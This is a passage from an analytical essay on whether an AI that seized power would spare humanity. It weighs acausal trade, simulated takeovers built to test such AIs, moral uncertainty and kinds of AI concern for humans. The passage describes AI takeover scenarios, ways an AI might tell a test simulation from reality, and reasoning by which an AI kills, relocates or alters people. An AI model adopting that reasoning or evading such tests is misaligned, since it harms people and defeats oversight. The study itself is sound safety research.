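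Some participants doubted that such a resolution would last. A person who has been safe for a million years may feel no need to honour it, just as an adult ignores a childhood vow to spend every penny on comic books. Matolcsi answered that a child who vowed to spend a hundred-millionth of his future fortune on action figures probably would keep his word. The doubters replied that people part with small sums easily because extra money matters less to them the more they have, whereas future utilitarians might value each additional galaxy as much as the last.

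Even survivors who care about people in lost worlds have an alternative to paying an AI. They could work out what those people were like and simulate them in the survivors' own universe. Soares thinks this might avoid some of the overhead of trade. It could continue people's lives in a way some of them would accept, but it would give the AI no reason to leave anyone alive.

### Whether enough worlds keep control

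Soares's other main doubt is about *f*. A 20% chance that humanity keeps control doesn't imply that it will do so in 20% of branches, because the uncertainty may only be about whether the problem is easy or hard. If it's hard, nearly every branch that starts from the present may fail. Soares calculates that if victory would have taken 75 lucky quantum events, each with a 50% chance, survivors could not buy even one star for each lost world with everything they had. At the figures used above, where survivors offer a millionth and *c* is one ten-billionth, 14 such events are enough to make the offer too small.

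Matolcsi and others replied that chance has more influence than this. Suppose Soares's lifetime of work makes takeover less likely by one part in ten billion. His conception depended on chance events at the quantum level, so chance alone can change the probability of takeover by that much, vastly more than one part in 2⁷⁵. If his work made less difference than that, Matolcsi argued, Soares would do more good by buying bed nets against malaria. Soares accepted that chance differences in several decades of births could change a great deal, but was less sure about chance events in the last few years before a takeover.

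This reply refutes the most extreme estimate but doesn't show that trade would work. If only one branch in ten billion kept control and survivors offered a millionth of their resources, each lost world would receive 10⁻¹⁶ of a universe's resources, a million times too little to cover a *c* of 10⁻¹⁰. The commenter who made the argument most carefully acknowledged that trade would be difficult with so few survivors.

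However, survivors need not have branched off recently. Matolcsi sees no reason to count only worlds that shared humanity's history until this year, since worlds that split off 200 years ago may have been more careful. Soares replied that going back further adds survivors but also adds lost worlds for them to rescue, and that these survivors would feel less attached to people here. The formula already accounts for the number of lost worlds, since only the ratio *f*/(1 − *f*) matters. The weaker attachment would reduce *s*.

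The payment an AI can expect also depends on what it knows about *f*. As an invented example, suppose it's equally likely that control is easy, so that 99% of worlds succeed, or hard, so that one in a trillion does. An AI that finds itself in power should be about 99% sure that control is hard. But in the remaining 1% of cases, there are 99 successful worlds to pay for each failure, so the AI can still expect about as large a share as the survivors offer. Once it learns for certain that control was hard, the expected payment drops to almost nothing, so it would have to commit to sparing people before it found out. Matolcsi would rather have survivors pay for civilisations that never had much chance, as an insurance pool pays for unlucky members.

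### Many possible AIs and many possible bidders

Survivors wouldn't know which AIs had taken over in other branches or what those AIs wanted. Soares pointed out that some would make paperclips, others giant gold obelisks, and so on. Matolcsi proposes that survivors choose at random from the AIs humans might have built. If an AI controls one lost world in a billion, survivors will choose it about one time in a billion, so across all the branches each AI's goals receive their fair share of the payment.

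This works only if the AIs the survivors choose really exist somewhere. Soares argued that survivors could at best guess plausible civilisations, most of which would never have occurred in any branch. If their guesses contained 50 more coin tosses' worth of uncertainty than nature does, only about one payment in 10¹⁵ would reach a real lost world. He withdrew this objection after discussing it privately with Matolcsi. Survivors could, for instance, watch for a real civilisation in their own region of space that was about to launch such an AI, and use it as their sample. He still thought payment would mostly amount to sale to nearby aliens, but conceded that the proportion of aliens who would buy humans under an agreement was not vanishingly small.

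Others might outbid the survivors. An AI in another branch that wants staples could offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the AI in this branch turned its last planet into staples. Matolcsi expects few bidders to want Earth in particular. Humans already care about Earth, and some would give a galaxy for it, but an AI that valued all planets equally would not. His reply is reasonable for Earth as a whole, but it only shows that humans would be willing to bid a lot, and *f* limits how much they can bid.

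### Simulated takeovers

Matolcsi designed his own proposal for AIs that don't reason acausally. If humans keep control, he wants some of them to simulate many civilisations on the verge of building powerful AI. The simulations must be good enough to fool an AI that has just seized power and hasn't yet built much cleverer successors. An AI passes the test if it stops anyone building a dangerous rival, otherwise leaves people unharmed, and rewrites itself so that it lets them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it starts investigating whether its world is real. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that fails gets at most a server to run on.

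An AI that took over the real world could not rule out being in one of these tests. Suppose there are nine simulated takeovers for every real one, and the AI considers itself equally likely to be in any of the ten. If it spares Earth, it has a 10% chance of losing one planet and a 90% chance of gaining ten. Matolcsi accepts that delay would lose the AI far more than a planet, and proposes raising the reward to cover the loss.

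The number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all of reality, because giving ten planets to each of a million simulated AIs yields as many paperclips as giving ten million planets to one. Soares argued that the simulations therefore add nothing for such an AI. Matolcsi largely agreed, but kept them in the plan because an AI might be swayed by the odds that it is in a simulation even if it ignored promises from other branches.

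An AI of that kind has to find the simulation believable and care about something outside it. In 2022 Soares argued that an AI would know when it was in the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation humans could run. It could also look for things that are hard to fake, such as a real stock market's reaction to a superintelligent trader. Matolcsi replied that these tests would expose simulations run with today's technology, but not ones built by people who controlled galaxies. Those people could put living civilisations on real planets under a false sky, or even interfere with the AI's thinking. He doubts that he would want them to interfere, and he wants everyone in the simulations to end up glad to have existed. But under that rule, an AI that was always miserable could infer that its world was real, since kind simulators would not have created it,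 and could then feel free to kill everyone.

The AI also has to guess what the simulators want. Soares asked why they would reward kindness to humans rather than, say, skill at making corkscrews. Matolcsi thinks that an AI in a simulated human civilisation would naturally suspect that descendants of humans were running the simulation, and that reading proposals like his would strengthen the suspicion. A commenter pointed out that an AI that had conquered its universe could also run simulations, and reward young AIs for ignoring humans. Matolcsi answered that the rewards would take most of the resources, and that an AI has no reason to give away more than a planet to regain one.

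Soares separately argues that punishing simulated AIs would fail, because an AI that gave in to threats would attract more of them. Matolcsi tries to avoid this problem by offering only rewards and never making an AI worse off than if nobody had created it. An AI might not see the difference, and Soares did not accept that the proposal avoids threatening an AI that weighs each copy's experience equally.

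### Whether the AI would reason this way

An AI capable of taking over might not reason in the way acausal trade requires. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) points out that agents who use acausal theories do not necessarily acquire more resources than others, so competition need not favour them. Developers who train an AI to succeed at tasks may never give it an occasion to consider other branches of history. Matolcsi acknowledges that the AI might dismiss the idea, as many shrewd people do. He suspects that such an AI would struggle to escape its developers, but many practical people are good at politics without being interested in simulations.

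Timing is another obstacle, because the AI gives up the most by sparing people during and soon after the takeover, when it may still be poor at predicting agents in other worlds. One participant in the thread noted that the survivors would know this. They would have no reason to make offers if they concluded that the AI's early decisions didn't respond to them. Trade would then depend on the AI realising early that such offers might exist, and delaying its expansion until it could evaluate them. Even a well-informed AI would not risk losing the takeover for a payment of a ten-millionth.

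Researchers could test part of this by giving AI systems problems like Newcomb's, with real rewards inside the experiment, and checking whether they make the same choice when the predictor is a copy of themselves. They could also test whether a system will give up a reward it can use for a larger one that advances its goal somewhere it will never observe. If it consistently refused, that would be evidence that no form of payment from other worlds would influence it, although later training could change its behaviour.

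### Counting the same payment several times

Greenblatt mentions aliens, acausal trade, ECL and simulations as ways outsiders might give an AI a reason to keep humans alive. The last three all require outsiders who care about people like us and have something to spare, and an AI that wants something those outsiders can provide outside its own world, so their chances aren't independent. Suppose someone gives each of the three a 40% chance. If they were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. But if the chance that both conditions hold is 45%, the combined chance cannot exceed 45%.

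The resources also can't be counted twice. Matolcsi says his simulations are basically the same thing as acausal trade, and both would draw on the same share *s*. If survivors spend a millionth of their resources on simulated AIs, they can't offer that millionth again through prediction alone, unless the AI accepts the same paperclips for both.

The prospect of selling humans to aliens is a more independent reason for the AI to spare them, since the AI need not believe in other worlds or have an unusual decision theory. It still assumes that kindness towards weaker beings is common among evolved species. Christiano uses similar evidence to argue that an AI might be slightly kind, so anyone who doubts that human kindness is good evidence about other minds should think both alien buyers and a kind AI less likely.

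## Judging whether moral uncertainty would restrain the AI

An AI with no liking for people, and no prospect of being paid to spare them, might still hold back from killing them if it thought that doing so could be wrong. Moral uncertainty is doubt about what is right that remains even when someone knows all the relevant facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 and knows exactly how many children it could protect from malaria. She still doesn't know whether she must donate it or may spend it on a meal out, because she doesn't know how much she owes distant strangers. An AI could similarly know exactly what its factories would do to people but be unsure how much their deaths mattered.

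Moral uncertainty is the least developed of the three motives. Philosophers have mostly written about it in human decisions, and there seems to be no detailed account of how a misaligned AI would reason under it, so anyone assessing this motive has to borrow a theory written for conscientious people. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024) comes close. It argues that the universe probably contains very powerful beings, such as superintelligences or simulators, and that both people and AIs may have moral reasons to respect their norms. But Bostrom is asking what kind of superintelligence humans should build, and he doesn't weigh a misaligned AI's moral doubts against the resources it would give up.

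### How a small doubt could be enough

Suppose an AI gives probability *p* to the view that killing people is seriously wrong. Let *s* be the share of its resources it would give up to avoid killing them if it were certain of that view. If its concern shrinks in proportion to its confidence, it would give up a share of *p* × *s*. As with any other motive, it spares people when this is greater than the cost share:

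*p* × *s* > *c*.

Suppose *p* is one in a million and *c* is one in a billion. An AI that would give up everything to avoid doing something it knew was seriously wrong has an *s* of 1, so its motive is a thousand times stronger than it needs to be. If the AI would give up only a ten-thousandth, its motive has a strength of one in ten billion, which is less than *c*, so it kills everyone. The table shows the smallest *s* that would be enough to prevent this.

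| Probability that killing people is wrong | If *c* is 1 in a billion | If *c* is 1 in 60 billion (a month's delay) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 6 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 60 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 1 in a billion | everything | 1 in 60 |

The calculation assumes that wrongs and resources can be measured on one scale. If an AI wants paperclips and also cares somewhat about acting rightly, its choices between the two set that scale, much as a person's choices show how much money she would give up to avoid telling a lie.

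The problem is harder for an AI that only wants to do what is right, but thinks this probably means filling the universe with some particular thing. It has to compare two moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues argue that people can often do this, but that there may be several reasonable ways to do it. Suppose one view gives an animal's welfare a ten-thousandth of the weight of a human's, and another gives them equal weight. If humans matter the same amount on both views, animals matter ten thousand times more on the second. If animals matter the same amount on both, humans matter ten thousand times less on the second. Eating meat could be a grave wrong on the first comparison and a trivial one on the other. Depending on which comparison it used, an AI could likewise find that killing everyone matters enormously or hardly at all.

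### Weighing the stakes or dividing influence

Where theories are comparable, MacAskill and colleagues recommend multiplying probabilities by stakes, as the calculation above does. They call the strength of the reasons for an option its choiceworthiness. For each option, an agent multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by the probability of that theory and adds up the results. The agent then picks the option with the highest total.

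They defend this by analogy with ordinary risk. Julia is driving to work and thinks there is probably nobody crossing the road round a blind corner. She still shouldn't speed, because hitting someone would be much worse than arriving a little late. They see no reason to treat moral uncertainty differently.

An AI might instead follow whichever moral view it thinks most likely. It would then ignore any doubt about that view, whether one in a million or 49%. MacAskill and colleagues reject this rule partly because it depends on how finely someone divides up the theories. For example, Sophie might give 60% to utilitarianism, which requires her to kill one person to save ten, and 40% to a theory that forbids it. She then notices that there are two slightly different versions of utilitarianism and gives each 30%. The theory that forbids killing is now the one she thinks most likely, though she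 has learned nothing that supports it.

They also think it can be right to choose an option that is slightly wrong on every theory. Their example is Susan, who thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both and seems best. Sparing humans is a similar hedge for an AI, since it wastes only a billionth of the resources even on a view that gives people no value.

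The main alternative is to give each view a share of influence. In the simplest version, the AI gives each view resources in proportion to its probability. A view with a probability of one in a million gets a millionth of the resources, which is a thousand times what sparing people would take. The AI doesn't need to compare stakes, so *s* no longer matters and *p* only has to be greater than *c*. But the AI must also allow this share to be traded for people's safety, because a millionth of the universe won't help people if the AI has already boiled the oceans.

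Voting methods protect people less reliably. When theories only rank options, without measuring how much better one is than another, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule. It scores each option by the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it, and weights the scores by each theory's probability. Rankings leave out the fact that sparing people takes only a billionth of the resources, so a view with a one-in-a-million probability would almost always lose.

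When moral theories measure differences in value but can't be compared with each other, one method rescales each theory so that its values have the same variance across the available options. The result can then depend on which options the AI considers. Suppose it considers only two, expanding with humans alive or killing them and expanding, and two theories disagree about which is better. Rescaling makes the difference between the options equally large on both theories. If the AI gives one theory a probability of 999,999 in a million and the other a probability of one in a million, the first outweighs the second by 999,999 to one.

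The result changes if the AI also considers a third option, in which it never expands and harms nobody. This option has no value on the AI's main theory and does nothing wrong on the theory that forbids killing. The main theory's values now range from nothing to the whole universe, and sparing people loses only a billionth of that range. On the theory that forbids killing, sparing people is still worth the full range. Weighted by probability, the gain from sparing them is about a thousand times the loss. Whether people survive therefore depends on whether the AI considers an option it would never choose.

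### Knowing what is wrong without caring

All these methods are for an agent that wants to act rightly. MacAskill and colleagues define the appropriate choice as the one that a rational and morally conscientious agent would prefer. An AI that has learned from human writing will know what people call wrong, but it may not care, just as an atheist can know which foods a religion forbids and still eat them. An AI could be certain that killing people is wrong and have an *s* of zero, in which case its motive is also zero. Bostrom similarly expects superintelligences to recognise the reasons for following his cosmic norms and to act on the self-interested ones, but thinks they might act on the moral ones only if they had "intrinsic moral motivations".

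Nobody knows whether training would produce such motivations. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence, but the forum essay *Balancing safety and waste* points out that this doesn't rule out a tendency for AIs to become moral. Humans show that minds can come to value morality without anyone designing them to. The essay adds that this evidence could be biased, because people wouldn't be discussing the question if they had never developed morality. It calls relying on such a tendency "a terrible plan".

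Christiano's reply to the same objection about kindness is weaker when applied to moral uncertainty. Even an unkind species would ask whether its AI would be kind, but a species with no concept of morality would not wonder whether its AI had moral doubts.

The AIs that take over are also unlikely to be typical. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* predicts that future AIs will have better values, by human standards, than the average person, though it is far less certain what those values will be. If an AI does take over, the paper expects its values to be much worse than average. As an invented example, suppose 90% of AIs care about acting rightly, and 1% of those would seize power, compared with 20% of the rest. Then only about 31% of the AIs that seize power would care about acting rightly.

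This selection works mainly against AIs with strong scruples. An AI that would give up at most a hundredth of its resources to avoid doing something it was sure was wrong would hardly be deterred from a takeover that won it nearly everything. It could still spare people afterwards. If sparing them took a billionth of its resources (*c*), it would need to see only a one in ten million chance (*p*) that killing them was wrong. So an AI's willingness to take over doesn't show that it has no moral concern at all.

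The AI's probabilities could also change as it learns more. Bostrom notes that some reasons for good behaviour depend on particular kinds of uncertainty, which a better-informed civilisation may lose. An AI that expected to learn more would have a reason to wait, because it could kill people later but might not be able to bring them back. Waiting would also make sparing them easier to justify, because once people were in shelters, the AI would need only negligible resources to keep them alive. Even a tiny remaining doubt could then be enough reason to do so.

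### Moral views that favour replacing people

The argument for sparing people resembles a well-known argument for vegetarianism. In that argument, Harry thinks animals probably don't matter morally. But if they do, eating meat is a grave wrong, while a vegetarian dinner is at worst less enjoyable, so he should eat the vegetarian dinner. Some philosophers thought this argument worked on almost any reasonable set of moral beliefs, because no moral view seemed to require eating meat.

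MacAskill and colleagues reply that the total view in population ethics might favor eating beef. On this view, it is good to create any life that is better than neutral. Buying beef encourages farmers to raise more cattle, and cattle appear to have moderately happy lives. Someone who found the total view very plausible could therefore conclude that eating beef was better than not eating it.

Uncertainty about killing people has the same complication. Suppose each of the 25 billion or so stars in the quarter of a galaxy lost to a month's delay could support eight billion happy minds, which is an invented figure and probably far too low. The delay would then prevent 25 billion happy minds from existing for each person it saved. Let *q* be the probability the AI gives to the total view, and suppose that, on the view that forbids killing, killing one person is as bad as failing to create *X*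 happy minds. Then sparing people has the higher expected value only if

*p* × *X* > 25 billion × *q*.

For moral uncertainty to restrain the AI, killing one person has to be worse than failing to create *X* happy people, where *X* depends on how likely the AI finds each view. If it finds the two views equally likely, *X* has to be above 25 billion. If it gives the total view a 10% probability and the view against killing a one-in-a-million probability, *X* has to be above 2.5 million billion. An AI that cared only about morality might therefore kill people who would be spared by an AI that mainly wanted to make paperclips but had slight scruples about killing.

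Some people already hold views that could support part of this reasoning. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, considers unaligned AIs comparable to humans in moral value, based on various views on which consciousness is a physical process. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* compares three moral perspectives and says that work on aligning AIs is much more clearly beneficial on two of them than on the third, which it describes as among the most compelling. Neither position implies that an AI may kill people. Even if a world of AIs were as valuable as a world of humans, it could still be wrong to kill anyone to create it. But an AI that accepted such a view would have one less reason to think that losing humanity was bad.

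An AI that put enough weight on certain other moral views might care well for everyone now alive but allow no births, so that humanity died out. On critical-level views, creating a person is bad if that person's wellbeing would fall below some threshold, even if their life would be better than neutral. Anti-natalists think it is almost always wrong to have a child.

There are two good replies to the case for replacement. First, on person-affecting views, creating a new person is morally neutral, so creating happy minds would not make up for killing people. Second, the case weakens greatly if the AI gives each moral view influence in proportion to its probability, because the total view would still determine how its share of nearly the whole universe is used. The case is most damaging when the AI adds up expected value and treats each additional happy mind as worth as much as the last.

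### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

An AI could avoid setting a value for *X* by treating the ban on killing as absolute, which makes killing infinitely bad. MacAskill and colleagues show why this is risky with the example of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone mild harm. He is 99% sure that he should lie, but gives 1% probability to a view on which lying is always wrong, whatever the consequences. If that view makes lying infinitely bad, any probability above zero that it is true outweighs the ten lives, so Doug should not lie, a conclusion most people would reject.

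An AI that reasoned like Doug would spare people however small its doubt. But it would also have to consider views on which sparing them was infinitely wrong. Every option would then have some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, so its expected value would be undefined. MacAskill and colleagues say this problem has no wholly satisfactory solution. They add, though, that ordinary uncertainty about facts creates the same problem, since nobody can completely rule out an infinitely good heaven for churchgoers.

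One possible remedy is to ignore very unlikely views. An AI that ignored any view with a probability below one in 100,000 would ignore the one-in-a-million doubt and kill everyone. The weak-motive argument is therefore weakest when the AI gives almost no weight to the view that killing people is wrong. An AI that gave that view a 10% probability would not ignore it, and whether it spared people would depend on how much it cared and on what its other moral views implied.

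Another remedy is to cap how much value any theory can assign. MacAskill and colleagues think this has severe problems, including making the value of a choice depend oddly on facts about the past. But it would help humans, because the case for replacing them relies on the enormous number of minds a quarter of a galaxy could support. If the total view's value levelled off as the universe filled up, losing that quarter would hardly matter. Bostrom thinks human values are already somewhat like this, since people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI that applied a similar limit to its moral views could accept a month's delay even if it found the total view far more likely than the view that forbids killing.

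## Checking that the motive is about what humans themselves want

An AI could have a motive that concerns humans and easily outweighs the cost share, yet still leave nobody alive, just as a collector may love butterflies and kill them to pin them. Kindness, payment and moral scruples save people only if they favour the survival of the people who now exist, in a form those people would accept.

Soares made this his main reply to Christiano in the discussion under his 2023 post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak beings in precisely the right way, people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubted that the AI's concern would take that form. He calls the concern "pseudokindness" because he thinks "kindness" has too many associations. He considers the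 concept underdefined because an AI could satisfy the preferences of weak beings in many ways, and he expects most of them to go badly for humans.

### Granting people's wishes

Suppose an AI reserves a trillionth of its resources for granting whatever people wish for. By Ord's count of galaxies, that is about one star for every four people. Soares expects that only the most careful and conscientious people would use such wishes in ways that left them alive and well. He notes that many teenagers hold foolish philosophies and might commit to them permanently if they had the power.

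A baby is a harder case, because it wants milk and warmth but has no wish to grow up. If the AI serves only those wants, the baby stays an infant forever, but if the AI lets the baby age, the baby becomes someone with quite different wants. Parents settle this without noticing, by relying on a view of what is good for the child that goes beyond the child's own wishes.

Soares thinks things would go well if the AI followed people's extrapolated preferences, meaning what they would want after learning more and thinking longer. He thinks a superintelligence could work these out, but doubts that it would care about them in particular, rather than what people say they want, what their choices reveal, or what they want before they have thought much. A commenter in the wider discussion added more candidates, including a person's urges at this moment and the goals they would write down after thinking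 for an hour and talking with friends. An AI that cared about momentary urges might copy everyone's mental state and fill the universe with copies frozen in bliss.

Yudkowsky and Soares give seven examples in If Anyone Builds It of how an AI could care a little about "free people getting what they want" and still not produce a good future:

- It grants every wish, and humanity ends the first time somebody wishes for that.
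- It separates people so that they can't kill one another, and all but the most cautious ruin their minds or lives with badly chosen wishes.
- It builds a small habitable world and satisfies people's spite and vengefulness along with their love.
- It governs humanity by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It lets people change, but nudges the changes towards its own odd tastes.
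- It counts nearly all life forms equally as people, and builds a paradise for nematodes, which are the most numerous animals.
- It puts everyone's digitised brain into a simulated environment and leaves them alone, and whoever masters the environment first becomes a permanent dictator.

They stress that these are illustrations, and that they don't expect any AI to get even this far. Still, the prospects for survival on this list are better than those for happiness. People now alive would go on living in the small world, under the rule of the 2020s and under the AI's nudging. Some would survive their own wishes, and those who accept uploading would survive in the simulation. Only the unlimited wishes would certainly kill everyone, though the nematode paradise probably would too.

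The difference arises because Yudkowsky and Soares are asking whether people would flourish. They also imagine an AI that shares every human value except a liking for novelty, and so repeats the same best day forever. They don't think this is likely, but it shows that much more has to go right for a good future than for people to stay alive. Christiano defended only the claim that an AI might well not kill them.

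### Something slightly better close by

Soares argues more generally that when an AI can satisfy a weak motive in several ways, it can easily withhold even a trillionth of its resources from one of them if it could spend that trillionth on something it likes slightly better. He says he might pay $5 for all the fish to have their preferences satisfied, but not if the same $5 could set them on a path to becoming wiser and learning the meaning of friendship, which fits better with his other values. He guesses that people who met a young alien civilisation would also teach it about friendship, rather than fulfil its desires or leave it to mature by itself. He therefore doubts that human kindness is the kind Christiano has in mind.

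*If Anyone Builds It* compares an AI that wants to preserve humanity to people who would preserve nature only after removing its cruelties. The AI's other wishes would affect what it preserved, as theirs do, so it would probably preserve humans with some changes.

The commenter who listed the candidate preferences described how this might happen. A man may love his country's culture, but if he could rewrite any detail of it, he would make so many changes that others who loved the original might find the result abhorrent. People who love dogs might make them more obedient, prettier and less messy. In each case the person values a set of features, and anyone with enough power can build something that scores higher on them. Habryka expects an AI that cares about something human-like to prefer an idealised human to any real one. He speculates that for a language model this might be a mind much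 better than ours at producing internet text.

Liking a kind of creature also differs from wanting its members to exist. One commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* wishes chickens well and would spend a large fraction of their resources to end factory farming, but would not mind a future with no chickens. Sincere concern for a species can therefore fail to protect it. The comment doesn't directly contradict Christiano, since someone could hold this view and still refuse to kill a living chicken for a trivial gain.

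Whether a better alternative is fatal to people depends on whether the AI has to choose. Building idealised humans elsewhere doesn't require killing the present ones, so an AI could do both. Let *V*(people) be the value it places on sparing the people who exist, *V*(substitute) the value of the alternative, and *V*(both) the value of having the two together, all measured as shares of everything it wants. If it is going to make the substitute anyway, it spares people when

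*V*(both) − *V*(substitute) > *c*.

Suppose people are worth 10 billionths to the AI and the substitute 11 billionths. If the substitute completely satisfies the motive, having both is also worth 11 billionths, so the AI gains nothing by sparing people and kills them. Without the substitute, it would have accepted up to 600 times the loss from a month's delay to keep them. But if having both is worth 11.1 billionths, the extra 0.1 billionth is still six times the loss from a month's delay, and the AI spares people. So Soares's argument works when the substitute is close to perfect. Even a small additional attachment to the originals is enough to save them, just as a weak motive is enough when there is no substitute, because the AI loses so little by sparing them.

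The choice is harder to avoid when the alternative is an altered version of the same people, since nobody can be both altered and left as they are. Soares considered avoiding it by copying the alien civilisation, teaching one copy about friendship and giving the other what it wants. He was sceptical, but didn't explain why.

Some attachments do resist substitution. The commenter with the dog example pointed out that most people, even with godlike power, wouldn't take their friends apart and rebuild them to be more attractive. But the commenter considers friendship unusual because the people being cared for have shaped it. Over many generations they objected to bad care, and they often had enough power to make their carers listen. A Stone Age person with unlimited power would probably make his loved ones miserable, because he would lack what later generations learned from these objections.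 The commenter expects an AI to care about humans the way people care about animals or cultures, because humans will never have corrected it so thoroughly.

### Asking first, and stopping when refused

Christiano thinks Soares makes the target look much smaller than it is. He argues that normal people trying to help some creatures would try something else if the creatures really disliked the help. They would consult the creatures, learn that they don't want to be murdered, and so not murder them. He accepts that some utilitarians might, before thinking it through, "help" humans in a way most humans would consider as bad as murder, but he thinks this is specific to utilitarians.

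Christiano asks Soares to imagine a weaker species that can talk, has preferences about as coherent as ours, and is waiting for humans to arrive. One member thinks the humans might care a tiny bit about being nice and let the species carry on with a trillionth of the universe. Another is certain that the humans will have strong opinions about how its society should look and will transform it in a way about as bad as being murdered. Christiano finds this certainty implausible. He writes that attempts to respect someone's preferences often involve ideas like autonomy and self-determination, and that an agent doesn't have to go "all the way to extrapolated volition" to avoid killing everyone.

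His answer works because a refusal contains much less information than a full account of what somebody wants. An AI trying to give eight billion people the best possible lives would need to settle all the questions Soares raises about babies, teenagers and conflicting wishes. But it only has to describe its plan and listen for a no to avoid doing something they consider as bad as death, because the people affected then tell it what an outsider would find hardest to get right.

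Soares replied that he was more worried about creatures whose preferences aren't very consistent than about help that people dislike. Such creatures could endorse each step of a chain and end up somewhere they would have rejected if anyone had worked out their extrapolated preferences at the start. For example, a widower might ask the AI to take away his grief, then his boredom, then his irritation with his children. He would agree to every change and eventually become a contented stranger who doesn't remember his children.

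A helper could prevent much of this by showing the widower the likely end of the chain before the first step. The helper would still have to care what he thinks now, and give that more weight than the contented stranger's approval, but it wouldn't need a theory of ideal preferences. The case matters less for survival than for the quality of the future, because by Greenblatt's definition the widower counts as dead only if the AI kept the likely result from him.

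Several commenters doubted that people are as respectful as Christiano believes. In the comments on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research, Christiano asked whether humans who kept control of their future would kill aliens who wanted to stay on their own planet, or do something equally bad to them. One critic replied by imagining a planet of conscious creatures whose conventional morality says that the best future is to build a paperclip-maximising superintelligence and then die, along with their children, and become paperclips. The creatures would strongly object to any interference, but the critic predicted that a significant faction of humanity would demand a violent intervention.

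That is probably true, but the main reason to intervene would be the children, who haven't agreed to die and could grow up to want something else. A helper who stops when refused has to decide whose refusal counts, the planet's or the child's. People are fairly safe if the AI listens to individuals, but if it listens to whatever speaks for the group, a majority or a dictator could consent on everyone's behalf.

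Another critic's prediction is a bigger problem for Greenblatt. This commenter thought that humans would care about the aliens' preferences but give them somewhat less weight than their own. Humans might upload the aliens against their will, because the freed resources could support vastly more minds, and would probably not allow them a superintelligence. The aliens could live without a superintelligence, but if they regard uploading as death, forcing it on them is exactly what Christiano says ordinary helpers avoid. Christiano and this critic predict different behaviour, and neither prediction can be tested because humans have never met aliens.

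### Leaving people alone

One participant suggested that a helper who fears getting an alien's preferences wrong could take the easier course of leaving the alien alone, without giving it new power or wisdom. If the helper worries that the alien would reflect badly, it can also care about how the alien wants to reflect. The participant took doing right by someone to mean whatever that person would mean by "doing right by me". This seemed to them either as simple as it looks or dependent on details not worth worrying about.

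Vladimir Nesov, another participant, also took strict non-intervention as a first approximation. An AI could treat people and their surroundings as a closed system, allot it some computing power and let it run. He thought "satisfying preferences" was a misleading description because it suggests intervening to capture all possible value, when the aim should be to offer people acceptable options without manipulating them. He acknowledged, though, that a closed system can destroy itself, as humanity may be about to do with AI of its own making.

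Leaving people alone is also harder for an AI that has just taken over than for a traveller who finds a strange planet, because the AI would have to keep Earth intact and build elsewhere. Moving everyone into shelters would probably delay the AI less, but it is a large intervention. A motive too weak to make the AI leave people alone might therefore still be strong enough to make it relocate them, which many people would resist. An AI that feared a rival would also stop people from building another superintelligence, so at most it would leave them alone within limits.

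Even a crude measure of what humans want would probably include the wish not to die, which one commenter called simple and deeply ingrained. The same commenter observed that people do a lot to protect endangered species but next to nothing for what individual animals want. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because a conservation programme can succeed even if most of the animals alive at its start die. Similarly, an AI that had learned that humanity doesn't want to die out, but not that individual people don't want to die, could keep only a few thousand people alive.

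### What Soares conceded

Soares first guessed that the ways of caring were so varied that people would end up dead, unless distant aliens bought copies of them. He hadn't tried hard to quantify this and wasn't sure he would go above 90%. By the end of the exchange, he had moved somewhat towards expecting a random misaligned AI to keep existing people and warp them in a direction it prefers, persuaded by the argument that minds may commonly develop a preference about existing beings. He thought this plausibly supported such an outcome at a threshold of at least one in a thousand. He also allowed that an AI might confine humanity and then give people too much power before they had become wise.

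One in a thousand is a lower bound, so it doesn't show how far his estimate had moved. After the concession, the estimate also has to cover how much an AI would alter the people it keeps and whether they would agree, because the death toll depends on both. Making people slightly more trusting would not be a disaster, but people rebuilt to enjoy praising the AI would count as dead under Greenblatt's definition. Another participant already held the view Soares was moving towards, leaving aside trade with distant agents. With trade included, this participant expected things to go somewhat better, because some of those agents would care about people's extrapolated preferences.

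Being kept alive could also be worse than being killed. One commenter saw no reason why an AI that cares one part in a trillion about weak beings couldn't also be one part in a trillion cruel. They thought that, from a purely selfish point of view, it might be better to be killed and take their chances with copies of themselves elsewhere in the multiverse. Christiano agreed that an AI might well care about humans in ways that conflict with what humans want.

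### What outside payers would want

An AI that spares humans for payment will deliver whatever the payer asks for, so the same check applies to the payer's motive. In the comments on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research, one critic accepted that an AI had some reason to preserve humanity in case a buyer turned up, but denied that this meant people would straightforwardly survive. Some buyers might pay extra for a humanity that was fully preserved and had its own star system. Others might care about humans but prefer a pristine copy in stasis to one that had developed for millions of years in poor conditions. Others might want copies out of intellectual curiosity. The critic compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument for worshipping God just in case, which fails if there may be several gods who want different things. The critic therefore thought it wrong to assign more than a 50%, or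 really even 10%, chance to survival through trade.

Greenblatt found it surprising that the highest bidder would want to do something to humans that the humans considered nearly as bad as being killed. He expects much of the effort to keep humans alive to come from beings who want to fulfil human preferences without making a travesty of them. He thinks it is natural for such beings to have a rule against uploading people who regard it as death, unless there are no better options.

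The critic answered that aliens could care about so many different things that their values are unlikely to match the preferences of people now living. Respect for boundaries might be more common than other values, since it is an obvious point for different minds to converge on, but it can be put into practice in many ways. The critic expected aliens to respect human agency more as people respect a tree's than as they respect a dog's. A dog can show that it dislikes something, whereas someone who wishes a tree well has to decide almost everything for it. Many high bidders might then provide a pleasant zoo that also served their other purposes.

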